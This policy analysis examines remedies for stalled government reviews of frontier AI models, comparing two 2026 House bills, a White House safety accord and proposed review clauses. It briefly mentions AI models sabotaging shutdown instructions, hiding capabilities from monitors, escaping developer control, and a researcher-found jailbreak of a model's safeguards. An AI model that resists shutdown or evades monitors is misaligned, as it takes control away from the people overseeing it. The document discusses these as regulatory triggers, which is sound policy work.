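Letting an agency send a warning and keep investigating is the least predictable of the remedies, because the investigation has no end date. An agency that sends a warning should have to close the case or explain its concerns within, say, six months. This would give it a limited second chance to examine the deal, although the companies might already have merged their staff and systems.

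### Conditional clearance with a later review

Officials who have examined part of a case can let that part proceed. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 worked roughly like this, but nobody published the conditions for the broader release or a date for deciding on it.

Drug regulation has a longer record of conditional clearance. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, on condition that the company completes further trials. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials, and about a third of those had a trial past its planned completion date. Later that year, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a trial be under way before granting such an approval.

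The later review that follows a conditional clearance can lapse just as the original one can, so the clearance needs a date for that review and a rule for what happens if officials miss the date. Letting the conditions continue past the date gives officials little reason to finish, while ending them gives the developer little reason to help. A reasonable compromise would be to end the conditions on the date unless the developer has failed to supply what it promised.

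This approach suits a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can add users gradually and remove them if something goes wrong. It doesn't suit open models, which the developer can't withdraw after release. A merger falls between the two. The buyer can keep the target's staff and data separate for a few months, but engineers may leave while they wait.

### Public criteria and classified tests

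A developer can prepare better for a classified test if it knows what the test measures. Officials could publish a list of the abilities that concern them, such as breaking into a company network without human help, and keep the tasks secret. They could also publish a practice test of similar difficulty. Chinese developers already have something like this for political content.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would give the commerce secretary emergency powers over frontier models, would partly achieve this. The secretary would have to publish final orders and explain any redactions. Reports to Congress would be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. If the secretary has published methods for judging the risk, officials would have to apply them and include the results with their finding.

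That last rule gives the secretary a reason not to publish methods, because publishing none avoids the need to prepare such an assessment. Congress could remove that incentive by setting a deadline for publication. The main risk of publishing methods is that developers would train their models to do well on the practice test without making them safer. A secret test would catch some of this if its tasks were different enough from those in the practice test.

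### Two bills on emergency powers

An unfinished review does less harm if officials can still act on a danger later. House members introduced two bills on this subject on 23 July 2026, a few weeks after the Commerce Department had imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917) came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

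| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Center for American Progress proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commerce secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Homeland security secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred | Left to Congress |
| Duration of an order | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None stated | Temporary, with no number of days |
| If officials miss a deadline | The order can lapse | The order stands | Not addressed |
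| Courts | Challenge normally possible only after a final order | Challenge possible within 60 days of the order | Access to courts required |
| Congress | Receives each order within three days | Receives a report, with no deadline | Might be able to override |

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon, act without meaningful human oversight in ways such as a cyberattack, or escape its developer's or user's control. The secretary could act before any harm occurs, and before the model is released, because the power extends to development and internal use.

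The power covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), officials could raise this threshold by regulation. The bill does not let them lower it, so the power might not cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

The AI Kill Switch Act would normally apply only after a covered incident. This could be a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding a capability from monitors or pursuing goals that nobody intended, or it could be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so officials could not issue an order just because a pre-release test had gone badly. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year,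 unless officials change the definition.

This bill probably would not have covered the June action against Anthropic. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The bill's list of incidents does not include a jailbreak found by researchers. The Commerce Department could still have used its export powers, because the bill doesn't restrict them.

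The FRONTIER Act would be "the exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might get around this by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export policy, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

#### What happens when officials are late

The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. Suppose the secretary serves one on 1 March 2027, and the developer applies for a hearing on 11 March, the last day allowed. The secretary has until 10 April to decide the application, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April. A decision on 10 April would leave five days to issue a final order, which could last until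 14 July.

If the secretary decides on 16 April instead, the restriction will already have ended. The secretary can't then issue a final order, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in force, and can't repeat the provisional order without materially different facts. An overstretched department could therefore lose its power over a model that it still considered dangerous. Officials would presumably prioritise such a case, but the developer could make it harder for them to decide in time by applying on the last day and submitting a lot of evidence.

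Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company subject to an order has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the silence is "deemed to be a determination in the negative", and the order remains in place. Because the bill sets no end date for an order, it could last until the secretary withdrew it or a court intervened.

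An order should end if officials stop working on it, but not because a hearing ran a day late, and neither bill quite achieves this. The FRONTIER Act could let a judge extend a provisional order once, for perhaps 14 days, if the department showed that it was close to a decision. The AI Kill Switch Act needs an end date for its orders, and could adopt the FRONTIER Act's rule that each renewal requires a new finding on current facts.

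The FRONTIER Act would also delay court review. A developer could not challenge an order in court until it became final, which could take 45 days, except on constitutional grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this rule they would have ended before a developer could sue on any other grounds. The developer would have a hearing at the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order with adequate evidence, but the secretary would also choose the hearing officer.

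The Center for American Progress calls the two bills "early attempts". It wants its safeguards, including access to courts, to apply under any law that officials use to restrict a model, which would close the gap that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves for export controls. It also wants them to cover open models. Its proposed congressional override would be a weak safeguard if the President could veto it, as with arms sales.

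Neither bill appears to have left committee by December 2026, and both will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had seen no further action by September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* noted in mid-September that the House was about to break until after the midterm elections.

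### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Each company promises to do four things:

- monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking into systems
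- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls and receive the reports

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to develop shared standards themselves.

The White House gave dates later, after a meeting on 3 December. It said the companies would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026 (CNA, 2026). The companies committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

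The auditors could reduce the harm from a lapsed review, because someone outside the company would have looked at its controls even if the government had not. But the accord doesn't require a company to wait for an audit before releasing a model, or to send the report to the government, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who found a serious problem would report it to the board, which might well act on it, but nobody else would necessarily find out.

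Developers can easily plan around the accord because it can't delay a release. It may also be a step towards stricter rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February 2027.

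### Choosing and combining the remedies

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost in predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Court review of a lapse | Nobody can appeal when officials fail to decide | A court may reopen a clearance |
| Signed statements after a lapse | Outsiders can't tell whether anyone examined the case | Very small |
| Clock starts on a complete filing | The period runs out while documents or the model are missing | Start date uncertain unless officials have a deadline for checking |
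| One extension, with written reasons | A slow test or brief surge exceeds the limit | Longer wait, but with a known maximum |
| Fees that pay for reviewers | Too few staff for the number of cases | Small; the main cost is money |
| At-own-risk letters | Companies mistake an unfinished review for approval | High, because the letter has no end date |
| Conditional clearance | Officials have examined only part of the case | Moderate if the conditions have an end date |
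| Public criteria, classified test | Developers prepare badly, so the review starts late or needs more rounds | None; predictability improves |
| Temporary emergency orders | A danger appears after the review ends | High for the affected model, less if the trigger is narrow |
| Outside audits under the accord | The government never examines the developer's controls | Almost none |

Several of these remedies work better together. An agency may let reviews pile up if it collects fees but has no deadline, and it may rush its decisions if it has a deadline but no new staff. The clauses below combine most of the remedies in a two-stage review of frontier models. They are an illustration, and no legislature has proposed them. The first stage allows 30 days, which should be enough for a model that resembles its predecessor, and the in-depth stage allows up to 90 days for new tests and fixes.

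1. A developer must file with the authority before it gives outside customers a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or that passes a set score on the authority's published practice test.
2. The authority has five working days to accept the filing or send a single list of everything missing. If it does neither, the filing counts as complete. The clock starts once the filing is complete and officials have working access to the model.
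3. Within 30 days the authority must clear the model, clear it with conditions or open an in-depth review. To open one, it must state in writing which published criterion the model may fail.
4. If the authority does none of these in time, the developer may release the model. The officials in charge must publish a signed statement of what they tested and what they did not.
5. An in-depth review lasts 60 days. The authority may extend it once, by up to 30 days, with written reasons. It may not ask the developer to withdraw and refile.
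6. If the in-depth review ends without a decision, the developer may release the model only to the partners named in its filing, and may go to court. Within ten days the court must set a final date for the decision. If the authority misses that date, the restriction ends.
7. Any condition ends after 180 days unless the authority renews it with new written reasons.
8. The authority may classify its test tasks but must publish its criteria and tell the developer the result.
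9. Developers pay a fee that the authority may spend only on reviews. Small and non-commercial developers are exempt.
10. The authority may reopen a clearance only if the developer gave false information, materially changed the model, or reported an incident that revealed an untested risk.

A developer with a complete filing would get a first answer, or permission by default, within about 37 days. A contested review could take about 127 days before any court case. Clause 6 would hurt developers of open models most, because releasing a model to a few partners is of little use to a company that wants anyone to be able to download it.
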